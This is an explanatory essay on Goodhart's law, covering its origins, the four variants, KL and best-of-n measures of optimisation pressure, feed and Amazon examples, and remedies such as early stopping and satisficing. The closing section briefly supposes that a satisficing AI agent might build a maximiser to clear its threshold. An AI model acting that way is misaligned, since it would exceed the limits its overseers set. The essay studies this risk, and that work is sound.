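# Goodhart's law: when optimising a metric goes wrong, is the metric at fault or the optimising?

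## Goals, metrics and the gap between them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want it to track once they start using it to guide their decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart first made the observation about monetary policy in 1975, and others have since applied it to exams, crime statistics, academic publishing, social media and the training of AI systems. Almost everyone who writes about the law accepts that the failure happens, but they disagree about its cause and therefore about the remedy.

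Suppose a social media company ranks posts by how long it expects each user to spend on them. A year later, average time on the app has risen by a third, and in the company's own survey more users than before say the app leaves them worse off. Two employees accept these figures but disagree about what went wrong. One thinks the company chose the wrong metric, an error that showed up in the survey but was there from the start, because time spent and benefit to users were always different things. She would look for a better metric. Her colleague thinks time spent was a decent guide at first, when ranking by it mostly filtered out posts that nobody wanted to read, and that the mistake was to keep optimising after the easy gains had run out. He would keep the metric but optimise it less.

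### The 1975 remark and its rewordings

Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he made the remark. The British authorities had adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". He first gave that paper at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, credits the paper with the first reference to the law.

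Monetary targets were in fashion at the time. Central banks could not set inflation directly, so they tried to control it through the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways of counting money (cash alone, or cash plus various kinds of bank deposit), and each country tended to pick the count that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. He expected some of that, given the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the counts that central banks had chosen as targets. This prompted his remark in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

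This evidence is suggestive at best. The counts that nobody targeted serve as a rough comparison group, which most anecdotes about metrics lack. But when someone chooses the candidate with the best past fit, part of that fit will be luck, and it would have weakened afterwards even if nobody had targeted it. Goodhart himself called the remark "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He contrasted it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may not survive the new one. Goodhart thought his own law contained the core of that argument and added that authorities who have set a target want to be seen to hit it, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others to claim a success.

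The best-known wording came two decades later, from other fields. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The popular version of the law is about a measure, which is a single quantity. Goodhart's original was about a statistical regularity, which is a relationship between two quantities, in his case money and inflation. The inference from money to inflation failed, even though the central banks' figures still measured money as well as before. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, gives two counterexamples to the popular version. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and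 this does not make temperature a bad measure of what the thermostat is there to control. The number of smallpox infections remains a very good measure of progress for people whose target is to eliminate smallpox. In both cases the target is the thing people want. Davies reads the original law as being about policy that relies on stand-ins for the "internal states of complex systems", which nobody can observe directly.

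Even the original wording has exceptions. The essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* reports one from the economist Noah Smith. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease, and the correlation held after governments promoted hand-washing in kitchens and schools. Smith concludes that Goodhart's sentence is plainly false. That seems a little harsh, since Goodhart wrote only "will tend to". It is fairly clear that this regularity survived because washing hands prevents disease. A regularity is at risk when someone can push one quantity up without moving the other.

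Campbell's law is closely related to Goodhart's and may be older. The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more weight an indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was police departments under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes Campbell's focus on participants who exploit a metric from Goodhart's focus on an inference that breaks down when the rules change.

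### Goal, metric and residual error

The goal, G, is what someone wants, such as users being better off. People usually can't measure it directly, so they optimise a measurable quantity instead, such as minutes on the app. This is the metric or proxy, M. The residual error is the part of the metric that does not reflect the goal, which is M minus G when both are on the same scale.

To compare minutes with benefit, suppose that a minute on the app typically brings a user one unit of benefit. Someone who spends 30 minutes and gets 25 units has a residual error of 5. Someone who spends 90 minutes, most of them past the point of enjoyment, and gets 10 units has a residual error of 80. Even a large error is harmless if it is the same for every option. If minutes overstated the benefit of every possible feed by exactly 80 units, ranking feeds by minutes would give the same order as ranking them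 by benefit, and the company would lose nothing by using minutes. Using minutes causes problems when the error differs between options, especially when it is large among the options that score highest.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalise this in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Each possible state of the world s has a goal value G(s) and a metric value M(s). The person in charge, whom they call the regulator, does not know enough to act on G(s) but can act on M(s). The regulator picks a threshold c and admits only states where M(s) is at least c, so raising c makes the selection stricter.

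Optimisation pressure is how strongly someone selects options for a high metric score. Over-optimisation means raising the metric past the point where the goal stops improving or gets worse. The two are easily confused, and the dispute depends on distinguishing them. A good thermostat holds a room within a degree of its setting, which involves a lot of pressure but no over-optimisation. If the metric is poor enough, even a little pressure can cause over-optimisation.

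### Two gauges of pressure

Researchers who study over-optimisation need to say how much pressure they applied, and they have two common ways of doing it.

Best-of-n is the simpler method. It draws n options, scores them all with the metric and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimisation pressure. At n = 1 there is no selection, while at n = 1,000 the winner has beaten 999 others. A feed that chooses the next post from 1,000 candidates by predicted viewing time uses best-of-n with n = 1,000.

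The other gauge, KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, also covers methods that do not work by drawing and discarding. It measures how far optimisation has moved the distribution of outputs from where it started. If P is the starting distribution and Q is the optimised one, the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of Q(x)/P(x) over outputs x drawn from Q. The logarithm is large when optimisation has made x much more common. The divergence is zero if Q and P are identical, and it is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

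Selection by threshold gives the easiest case. If one option in a hundred clears the bar, each survivor has become a hundred times more likely than it was, and the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. One might guess that best-of-n works out at log n, since it does something like taking the top 1/n of the options. OpenAI, the AI company, explains in a post on the mathematics of the method that this is roughly correct and that the exact figure is a little lower:

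KL divergence of best-of-n = log n − (n − 1)/n

The correction arises because the best of n draws is not always in the top 1/n of options. If every option has a rank u between 0 (the worst metric score) and 1 (the best), with no ties, an ordinary draw is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, this is 6.9 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats.

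Pressure measured this way grows slowly because of the logarithm: beyond the first few draws, every tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats. Reinforcement learning adjusts the AI system itself so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. OpenAI's researchers typically reached around 10 nats with this method before results on the true objective began to fall. They would have needed an n of around 60,000 to reach 10 nats with best-of-n.

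Neither gauge depends on the goal. The formula gives 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 whether the metric is excellent or worthless, so an experimenter can vary the pressure while holding the metric fixed, or change the metric while holding the pressure fixed, and study each effect separately. But OpenAI cautions that "not all nats are equal", since best-of-n and reinforcement learning can produce different results at the same KL divergence. Both gauges also take the pool of options as given. If video makers notice that long videos do well and start padding theirs, the pool changes, and a calculation that compares the feed's choices with the new pool won't show the change.

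### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four forms, building on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant. The basketball example below is from Manheim, and the others are from their joint paper.

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high metric score also selects for favourable error. Height goes with skill at basketball, but among very tall people the best few players are unlikely to be the very tallest.
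- Extremal Goodhart: optimisation reaches conditions in which the metric no longer tracks the goal as it did before. A wind gauge may read accurately in ordinary weather and too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, just when damage is most likely.
- Causal Goodhart: the metric and the goal are correlated, but raising the metric does not raise the goal. A teacher who alters the marks on a test raises the scores, and nobody has learnt anything more.
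- Adversarial Goodhart: agents with aims of their own act on the metric, or exploit it, once it is a target. In a story that may be legend, the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras.

The forms have different triggers. Regressional and extremal failures require only that someone select from existing options. In the causal form, the person in charge intervenes in the system and thereby changes the relationship between the metric and the goal. The adversarial form requires other people, who may pursue their own goals through any of the other forms. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional form as the most basic because it affects every inexact metric. Whether it can do harm or only produce disappointing results depends on how the error is distributed.

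They add that the forms often occur together, and the imagined feed could easily show all of them. Some posts have the longest viewing times only because somebody left the phone on the table. Spending half an hour a day on the app may go with seeing more of one's friends, but that may no longer be true at five hours. An autoplay button adds minutes without adding anything people came for. The padded videos are made by people who know how the ranking works. The two colleagues could not tell from the survey result alone which of these had happened, or in what proportion.

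### Useless or harmful

Manheim and Garrabrant describe over-optimisation as using a metric to the point where further use is "ineffective or harmful". Further optimisation does nothing for the goal under weak Goodhart and sets it back under strong Goodhart. Suppose the company could measure its users' wellbeing directly on a ten-point scale, and that it rose from 6 to 7 as average use went from 30 minutes a day to 40. If wellbeing stays at 7 when use reaches 50 minutes, the failure is weak, because the company's effort and the users' extra ten minutes a day have brought no benefit. If it drops to 6.5, the failure is strong, even though users are still better off than at the beginning. The complaint in the survey, that the app now leaves more people worse off than before, suggests a more serious failure, in which wellbeing falls below its starting point.

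Strathern's sentence concerns only the quality of the measure, so we cannot tell from it which of these to expect. She adds that the more people expect good exam results, the poorer the exam becomes as a "discriminator of individual performances". That could happen because teachers drill their students in exam technique. It could also happen because nearly everyone has learnt the material and the marks have bunched near the top, in which case the exam has become a worse measure even though the students have learnt more. So evidence that a metric has lost its correlation with the goal is not enough to show harm, though much writing on Goodhart's law treats it as if it were.

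### Where the views divide

There are three main views of what goes wrong. Some people blame the metric. They hold that when optimising it to the limit gives a bad result, this only exposes error that was already in the metric, so the solution is a better one. Davies comes close to this view when he advises people to target what they care about, even if something else is much easier to measure. Others blame the optimising, because they think any usable metric is imperfect and the mistake is to push it so far. OpenAI's warning that developers should take care not to optimise a proxy too much reflects this view. A third group holds that no fixed metric can stand for the goal, however carefully it is built or gently applied.

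One difference between them is whether the error existed before the optimising began. If minutes always overstated the benefit of certain posts, it makes sense to say that the feed's metric was wrong from the start. It is harder to say this of the cobra reward, because a dead cobra did mean one cobra fewer until people responded to the reward by farming cobras.

People who blame the metric and people who blame the optimising also disagree about whether a good enough metric is available. If one is, optimising less hard looks like a stopgap. If every candidate has errors, somebody still has to decide how hard to optimise. Critics would say that "unregretted user minutes", Elon Musk's stated target for the platform X, has errors of its own. People who blame the optimising can accept that a perfect metric would be safe at any level of optimisation, but say that this doesn't help anyone who lacks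 one.

They also differ over whether there is a definite goal for a metric to match. Manheim's example is education, which people want to produce satisfied lives, employable graduates, curious minds and informed citizens. These outcomes take a long time to appear and often conflict, and a committee whose members rank them differently may have no single quantity in mind. He recommends discussion, compromise and accepting a good enough outcome rather than seeking an optimal one, but he does not recommend abandoning metrics. If he is right about the goal, "M minus G" has no definite value in such cases, and the two colleagues with their survey would first have to agree on what they meant by "better off".

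## The view that the metric is at fault

The employee who blames the company's choice of metric can give a short argument for doing so. People who agree with her mostly just state the conclusion or act on it, so the steps below are a reconstruction of the argument.

1. If a metric ranks every option as the goal does, the option with the highest metric score is also the best one for the goal.
2. So if the highest-scoring option turns out to be worse for the goal than some other available option, the metric ranks at least those two the wrong way round.
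3. Optimising a metric does not change how it scores the options, so it ranked those two wrongly before anyone optimised it.
4. Hard optimisation therefore exposed an error that was already there, and the remedy is a better metric.

Suppose the company can choose between three feeds, and that someone has found out how much each of them benefits a typical user.

| Feed | Minutes a day | Units of benefit |
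|---|---|---|
| A (the current feed) | 30 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 32 |
| C | 90 | 10 |

Ranking the feeds by minutes puts A and B in the right order but puts C, the worst feed, on top. A company that considers only A and B will choose B and notice nothing wrong. If it searches harder, it will find C. C would have had the same 90 minutes and 10 units even if nobody had found it, so on this view the harder search only revealed a flaw that the metric already had.

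The step from 1 to 2 is valid, but the step from 2 to 1 is not. A good result shows only that the metric ranked a good option highest, and it may still have serious errors lower in the ranking. A high correlation with the goal doesn't guarantee a good result either, because a metric can rank nearly every pair of posts in a pool of thousands correctly and still give its highest score to a bad one.

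### Who holds the view

The blogger noahmacca comes closest to stating this view in *Tech's Optimization Power*, which argues that tech firms are far better at pursuing a metric than at picking one, and that they should select better targets. Linden (2023) similarly describes YouTube as a "giant optimization machine" whose teams and systems will maximise whatever metric they have. If that is right, the choice of metric matters a great deal.

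Edwin Chen worked on what the AI systems at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter should optimise. In *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?*, he recalls that optimising watch time at YouTube produced videos that were long for the sake of being long, and that optimising engagement at Facebook put the Hooters chain at the top of a search for restaurants in Houston. He responded by looking for a metric closer to what people value, rather than by proposing to optimise less. In the full version of his proposal, on the blog of his company Surge AI, he suggests training the ranking models on the new metric and setting the whole company a target of, say, a 15% rise in a quarter. Surge AI sells human ratings, so he has a commercial interest in this remedy. He later made a similar complaint about AI developers in Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are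 Diverging* (2025), saying that optimising for LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes, is "basically optimizing for clickbait".

Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* endorses better metrics as the remedy, but warns that optimising for survey responses alone would probably fail in predictable ways.

### Over-optimising on purpose

If hard optimisation exposes errors in a metric, a designer can optimise hard to look for those errors before using the metric to make decisions. She scores a large pool of options with a draft metric, has people examine the few highest-scoring ones, corrects the metric and repeats the process.

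Checking the top-scoring options can reveal ones that the metric overrates much more efficiently than checking options at random. Suppose that one post in a thousand scores far above its worth. Someone who checks 100 random posts has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. Someone who ranks 10,000 posts by the metric and reads the top 20 will probably see several, because the error raises their rank. But valuable posts that score badly will never reach the top, so the designer still needs a random sample or a second measure to find them.

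Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think* has a detailed case from Amazon, taken from a book by two former executives, Colin Bryar and Bill Carr. When Amazon expanded beyond books, it wanted to offer a better selection, and it measured selection by the number of new detail pages, each of which describes one item for sale. The retail teams added items by the hundreds and thousands, but sales did not follow. Some of the new items were ones that few customers wanted, and they cost money to store and took up warehouse space that popular items needed. Managers then revised the metric in steps:

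- the number of times customers viewed detail pages, so that a page nobody looked at earned no credit
- the percentage of those views where the item was in stock
- the percentage where the item was in stock and ready for two-day shipping

Jeff Bezos worried that the last version was too narrow. His colleague Jeff Wilke thought it would bring improvements across the retail business, and Bryar and Carr report that it did. They are describing their own company's success, and they don't compare it with what would have happened otherwise. Still, each revision removed a way to score well without selling anything, and it would have been hard to list all of these ways in advance. A theoretical model summarised in Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* follows a similar pattern. Over-optimising a proxy eventually harms the user, and letting the user update the proxy restores some of the benefit.

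Amazon did not plan any of this as a test, and the errors left it with unwanted stock. It caught them because its leaders hold a weekly review, where they go through 400 to 500 metrics in 60 to 90 minutes and compare the ones that teams can control with results such as sales. In Commoncog's forum, a reader asked whether executives who judge these links by feel might mistake correlation for causation. The author replied that they can try to improve a metric for a few weeks, or neglect it, and see whether the result changes. That is better evidence than a past correlation, though sales can change within a few weeks for many other reasons.

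Another reader in the forum thinks it is a mistake to search for the right metric, because every metric eventually becomes useless for making decisions. This can happen when a metric has improved as far as it can and so gives no new information. But that doesn't make the metric wrong. Once smallpox infections reach zero, the count no longer helps anyone decide what to do next, but it never ranked a worse outcome above a better one.

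Chen proposes asking people about the goal directly. Suppose Facebook's aim is to help users feel closer to friends and family. Before choosing between two algorithms, it would show 1,000 raters the top five posts from each and ask how much closer each post made them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. In a trial, 100 raters scored their own Facebook feeds, and the average was 0.47 on a scale from −2 to +2. Chen compares this with web search, where a click can signal failure because a good results page may already show the answer. Search companies therefore pay people to rate relevance.

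These ratings are a metric too. One rater gave the lowest score to a friend's anti-vaccine post, which had made her want to end the friendship. A feed that hid all such posts would get better ratings, but the ratings would not measure whether she and her friend were closer a year later.

Chen also mentions a different kind of test, in which the team deliberately makes the algorithm worse. He says he often worked on recommendation systems where this raised users' satisfaction in surveys, which he attributes to the kinds of people who answer surveys. He gives no figures, but the method is useful because a team can apply it without measuring the goal in general. If the metric improves after a change the team is sure is bad, the metric has failed.

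### Designing a less flawed metric

Manheim gives the fullest practical advice on building metrics that keep working once they are in use. He argues that many failures are avoidable if designers agree on a coherent goal, work out what causes it and consider how people will respond to the metric. He also describes specific techniques, most of which have drawbacks.

| Technique | How it helps | Cost or limit |
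|---|---|---|
| Pre-gaming | Designers imagine how people could exploit a draft and amend it first | Rules against every trick can remove useful discretion |
| Diversification | Several measures cover more of the goal | It does little if people can exploit them all in the same way |
| Soft metrics | Human judgement supplements the numbers | People can flatter the judges |
| Secrecy | People can't aim at a metric they don't know | It wears off, and people may think it unfair |
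| Randomisation | Uncertain weights make exploitation less rewarding | The incentives fit the goal less closely |
| Monitoring | Regular reviews catch drift | It adds cost and delay |
| Limiting maximisation | People need only reach a standard | They may stop trying once they reach it |

Pre-gaming is a version of the test by over-optimisation that takes less effort, because the designers only imagine the optimising. Diversification deals with errors of omission. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, then science, art and physical education count for nothing, and Manheim argues that even a rough measure of the missing subjects can reduce the pressure to drop them. However, adding more tests doesn't address cheating.

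Only some of this advice makes the metric a better match for the goal. Secrecy and randomisation leave the metric's errors in place but make them harder to exploit. Limiting maximisation reduces the pressure on the metric, and Manheim says this is needed because failures are often the result of "too much optimization pressure". So although he is the leading author on better metrics, he doesn't hold that the metric is always at fault. He also doesn't think a limit is always safe. After a regulation capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule them as close to the cap as possible, and he thinks the crews may have ended up more overworked than before.

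### What the argument does not show

The four steps support the conclusion that the metric was wrong. People who hold this view often add that optimising it was no mistake, but that is a judgement about a decision, and it depends on what the company could have foreseen.

Suppose the company believes that ranking purely by minutes has an 80% chance of giving each user 10 more units of benefit and a 20% chance of leaving them 60 units worse off. A milder use of minutes would certainly give them 6 more. Ranking purely by minutes has an expected result of 8 − 12 = −4 units, so it is the wrong choice, even though it would probably turn out well. If it goes badly, the metric was in error and the decision was also a mistake. Now suppose the bad case would leave users only 5 units worse off. The expected result is then 8 − 1 = 7 units, which is more than the milder use would give, so ranking purely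 by minutes is the right choice even if it goes badly.

Manheim's work suggests that companies can often foresee trouble. He calls the problems with metrics "very predictable", and an earlier version of his paper says that some forms of the failure are unavoidable because of what metrics are. The company has a reason to hold back if it knows that some posts will be overrated by minutes and that these will collect at the top, even if it doesn't know which posts they will be. But it must expect more than ordinary inaccuracy. *Constructing Goodhart* points out that it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimising a nearly correct proxy does worse than not optimising at all. When the error is random, more optimisation still improves the goal on average in many cases.

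A bad result also reveals an error only to someone who can observe the goal. Amazon could see its sales, but the company with the feed cannot see benefit to users, so in practice it has to check minutes against another measure, such as a survey. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes external surveys of user regret to check whether platforms are serving people's long-term preferences. Such a survey is too slow and too small to rank millions of posts, but it can be good enough to judge a handful of feeds. It works best as a check while nobody is optimising for it. If the company makes low regret its new target, it will need another measure to check whether that target is working.

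Some bad results are not caused by errors in the metric. Suppose a company adjusts the length of its videos one minute at a time, keeping each change that raises viewing time. It settles on eight minutes because seven and nine both do worse. Viewers would spend longer on 30-minute lectures and get more from them, so the metric ranks the lectures correctly, but the search never reaches them. Step 1 concerns the option with the highest score, so it does not apply to a search stuck at a poor local optimum. This company needs a better search and might do well to optimise harder.

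The process of optimising can also do harm. A company might try out a thousand feeds on its users to find the best one. The winner may be excellent by any standard, but users will still have put up with the other 999. A defender of the view could reply that the company was really choosing between whole plans, including the trials, and that the metric should have counted the harm the trials did. But if every harm from optimising counts as an error in the metric, then "the metric was at fault" is true by definition and explains nothing.

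The same move is more reasonable for the cobra reward. Step 3 takes the options as fixed, but the reward led people to start farming cobras. A defender can say that the authorities were choosing between policies, and that paying for dead cobras was a bad policy from the start because people would always have responded this way. That seems right to me as a description, but no amount of data on dead cobras from before the reward would have revealed the problem.

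### When optimising less is a better metric

The colleague who wants to keep minutes as the metric and optimise less might propose a penalty for moving far from the current feed. Suppose B is 1 step away from A and C is 8, and the company subtracts 8 points per step from each feed's minutes. A scores 30, B scores 40 − 8 = 32 and C scores 90 − 64 = 26. The company chooses B, which is the best of the three for users.

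The employee who blames the optimising would say that the company has optimised minutes less hard. The employee who blames the metric would describe the same calculation as optimising a new and better metric as hard as possible. In general, if M(x) is the original metric, D(x) is the distance of option x from the starting point and β is the weight of the penalty, maximising M(x) − β·D(x) is maximising another metric. The translation also works in reverse, since any improved metric is the old one plus a correction.

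Some forms of restraint are slightly harder to describe as a change of metric. A KL divergence penalty applies to the whole distribution of outputs, so the new metric has to score distributions rather than single outputs. Stopping a search early, or choosing at random from the top few per cent as a quantiliser does, changes the procedure but not the scores. Manheim's limit on maximisation is easier to translate, and he lists it among the features of metrics. For example, if a salesperson gets a bonus for reaching 100 sales and nothing for further sales, the metric stops rising at 100.

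The two employees could therefore be arguing partly over words, but they also disagree about what the company knows. A feed D might also be 8 steps away, keep people for 85 minutes and bring them 70 units of benefit. With the penalty it would score 85 − 64 = 21, so the company would reject the best feed along with the worst. The penalty depends only on distance, which is the same for C and D, so the company needs information about benefit to keep D and reject C. If it can get that information at a reasonable cost, it will do better by correcting the metric in the ordinary sense. If it can't, the penalty at least protects users from C.

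The penalty also needs the right weight. At 5 points per step, the company would have chosen C, and at 11 it would have stayed with A. So the colleague needs some idea of how far to trust minutes, though he needs to know much less than someone who tries to correct them for each feed.

### Errors that nobody sees

Repeatedly correcting a metric will work only if somebody keeps finding the errors and has a reason to fix them. In a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, one participant expects people to notice when AI systems are slightly out of line with what they want, as they noticed that Facebook's news feed was optimising for clicks. The other replies that customers disliked the feed, which gave Facebook a commercial reason to change to a metric less focused on clicks. But the company has less reason to act on a problem that individual customers can't see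 in their own feeds, such as an echo chamber, where people happily read only what they already agree with. Outsiders can still see an echo chamber and put pressure on the company. The worst case is a harm that nobody notices or traces to the feed. Companies have an incentive to keep making changes only until the problems stop being visible.

This objection is stronger than the point that nobody can think of everything, because correcting visible errors can make the hidden ones worse. Suppose customers can see part of the residual error but not the rest. A company that corrects only the visible part will then rank posts by benefit plus hidden error. Posts that used to win because of visible error will drop, and some of the posts that replace them will have a large hidden error. The commenter suspects something like this happened when Facebook tried to reduce misinformation by promoting an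 official version of events that was often wrong, in ways that most official sources shared.

Facebook's change of metric in 2018 is at least a warning that a new metric may not fix even the errors people can see. To improve its feed, the company began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", and Partnership on AI reports that its measure of these drew on a survey panel of thousands of people. Yet according to Surge AI, the experiments that raised the new metric most also tended to boost low-quality content most, and Warzel, in *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us*, judges that the change largely failed to make Facebook less toxic.

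In the thread, the first participant grants that the argument applies to every metric, but answers that some goals are easier to specify than others. For example, "don't do something nearly all humans really dislike" is easier to specify than a healthy public debate. This helps avoid the worst outcomes, but it doesn't help much with a social media feed.

I think a better reply is that hidden harms can become visible. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, notes that sensitive content brings platforms unwelcome attention from the media, advertisers, app stores, politicians, regulators and investors, so a company may have to respond to problems its customers never complain about. Researchers can also look for harms that users wouldn't report. Stanford HAI's *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values* describes a study that gave some people a feed with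 highly anti-democratic posts moved down or replaced. They showed less partisan animosity, and they were just as engaged as people with an engagement-based feed. Few users would have complained that their feed was making them more hostile to the other party, but an experiment could detect it.

The reply has limits. Cunningham adds that platforms are reluctant to target sensitive content openly and often use proxies for it, which will have their own errors. Surveys of regret miss cases where people are wrong but content, and experiments measure only the outcomes that researchers thought to include. A company can't correct a metric for a harm that nobody suspects, but it can limit such harms by staying close to its current feed, provided that the feed isn't already causing them.

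## The view that optimising too hard is the fault

The colleague who would keep minutes and optimise less accepts that minutes are a flawed metric. He argues that every metric the company could use will have flaws, since a company that could measure benefit exactly would not need a stand-in for it. Nobody at the company knows how large the errors are or which feeds they favour, but the company does control how hard it optimises. In the first rounds, it chooses among feeds much like the ones people already use, and staff have a fair idea of what a minute on those is worth. In later rounds, the easy gains have gone and the company is choosing among feeds nobody has experience of, so each further round offers less benefit at more risk. The company may not know when the risk will outweigh the benefit, but it can expect that to happen eventually, so maximising without a limit is a foreseeable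 mistake.

The claim that the risk outgrows the benefit is the doubtful step, since ordinary random error usually leaves further optimising worthwhile on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error). If they are common enough, optimising the metric can undermine the goal. So the colleague needs a reason to expect very large errors among the options that hard optimisation finds.

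### The comparison with overfitting

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, looks for that reason in his own field. Someone who trains a system to label photographs wants it to label new ones correctly. She can't train on the photographs she sets aside to test this, so she trains on a different set, which is proxy data. She also can't train directly for the number of correct labels, because training works by small adjustments and needs a score that changes smoothly, so she uses a smoother score as a proxy objective. At first the system gets better on both sets. Later it keeps improving on the training photographs by picking up their accidental details, while its results on new photographs level off. This is called overfitting. If she carries on, the results on new photographs often get worse, and Sohl-Dickstein thinks they can end up much worse than if she had done nothing.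 He calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law and expects it with almost any goal, proxy and type of model.

He then asks whether the remedies for overfitting would work elsewhere.

| Remedy | In machine learning | One of his suggestions for elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Closer proxies | Collect training examples that resemble later use | Rewrite laws and incentives to reward what people want |
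| Penalties | Penalise large values of the model's parameters | Charge a little for every email |
| Noise | Add random jitter to the inputs | Admit students by a lottery that favours the top-ranked |
| Early stopping | Stop when results on held-out examples get worse | Suspend trading when share prices swing too much |
| Less capacity | Use a smaller model | Cap campaign spending |
| More capacity | Use a much larger model | Invest in basic research on clean energy |

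Most of these restrain the optimising, and he rates early stopping as the most effective protection against catastrophic overfitting. More capacity fits the colleague's view badly, though, because a much more powerful model can do better. Sohl-Dickstein shows this by fitting curves to ten points. A model with 4 parameters can't pass through them all but gives a sensible curve. One with 10 parameters hits every point but swings wildly in between, while one with 10,000 hits every point and stays smooth. He says that adding capacity works surprisingly well in machine learning, but that making institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals would be a terrible idea.

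Sohl-Dickstein is probably right about that, for a reason that shows a limit of the comparison. Overfitting comes largely from having too few examples, and more examples reduce it. If the company's feed is optimised for minutes that bring no benefit, data on minutes from a million more users won't help. Machine-learning researchers can also use held-out examples to check easily and fairly directly whether they are meeting the goal. Few of Sohl-Dickstein's suggestions for other fields include a similar check. An exchange that suspends trading when prices swing, for example, limits an activity without checking whether the market has started to serve people worse. He calls his own social examples "possibly facile".

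### Why unusual options are risky

The essay *Don't over-optimize things* gives a reason that doesn't depend on machine learning. Alice, a busy executive, is going to be late for a meeting in a nearby city and asks her assistant Bob to get her there as fast as possible. Bob finds that a taxi would take about 90 minutes and the train longer, but he keeps looking. A helicopter would take 65 minutes, a driver willing to break the speed limit would take 60, and the helicopter with a speeding driver to the helipad would take 57. He ends up considering clearing the street for a private jet and having a skydiving instructor jump with Alice onto the hotel roof.

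Each plan scores better on the metric than the one before, but after the taxi the plans get worse. Bob thinks of taxis and trains first because they are common, and they are common because they usually serve travellers well in ways that Alice never mentioned, such as being legal and not very dangerous. His first ideas therefore reflect a lot of knowledge that his metric leaves out, and he loses it as he searches further. The company's current feed could also reflect such knowledge if users and staff have been complaining about its worst features for years, whereas a feed selected only on minutes has not been shaped by those complaints.

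The essay puts only part of the blame on the optimising. It recommends spending more time thinking about the purpose, perhaps 3–30% of the time spent on an activity, and sometimes optimising less hard. If Alice had asked for the fastest legal journey under £200, Bob could have searched as hard as he liked without much danger. But it is hard to list every condition beforehand, and few people would think to rule out a parachute.

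### Stopping early

Early stopping needs a second measure that nobody is optimising. Suppose that each month the company optimises its feed a little harder for minutes of use and asks a panel of users to rate their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale.

| Month | Minutes a day | Panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 34 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 38 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 42 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 46 | 6.8 |
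| 5 | 50 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 54 | 6.2 |

If the company stops at the first fall, it stops in month 3 and goes back to the feed of month 2. But that fall may have been noise, and the feed of month 4 did better. If the company waits for two falls in a row, it stops in month 6 and goes back to the feed of month 4, but its users will have had two months of worse feeds. Waiting longer makes the company less likely to react to noise, but does more harm when the decline is real. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) develops a form of early stopping for AI systems that learn from rewards.

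In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth proposes a longer cycle, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best metric they can, optimise it until they notice things getting worse, then stop, try to build a better metric and start again. This uses both employees' remedies in turn. Its main attraction is that people need to know only whether the goal is rising or falling, not by how much or which neglected feature of the world is responsible.

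The guarantee is correspondingly weak. The cycle may never reach the best available outcome, and it may not even improve on the starting point, since the goal could start to fall as soon as optimising begins. Neth derives conditions under which maximising any fixed metric eventually does harm, and chill optimisation avoids that harm by not maximising for long enough to cause it.

### Satisficing and quantilisers

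Restraint can also be part of the rule for choosing. Satisficing means accepting any option that meets a threshold instead of looking for the best. Bob could have accepted any journey under 100 minutes and called a taxi.

A threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option someone will take. In the earlier three-feed example, a target of 40 minutes a day admits both feed B, the best for users, and feed C, the worst. A company that searches outwards from its current feed will probably reach B first, but the threshold doesn't rule out C. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation, raises the related problem that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to clear a threshold. A team with a target of 40 minutes could do the same by handing the job to software that maximises minutes.

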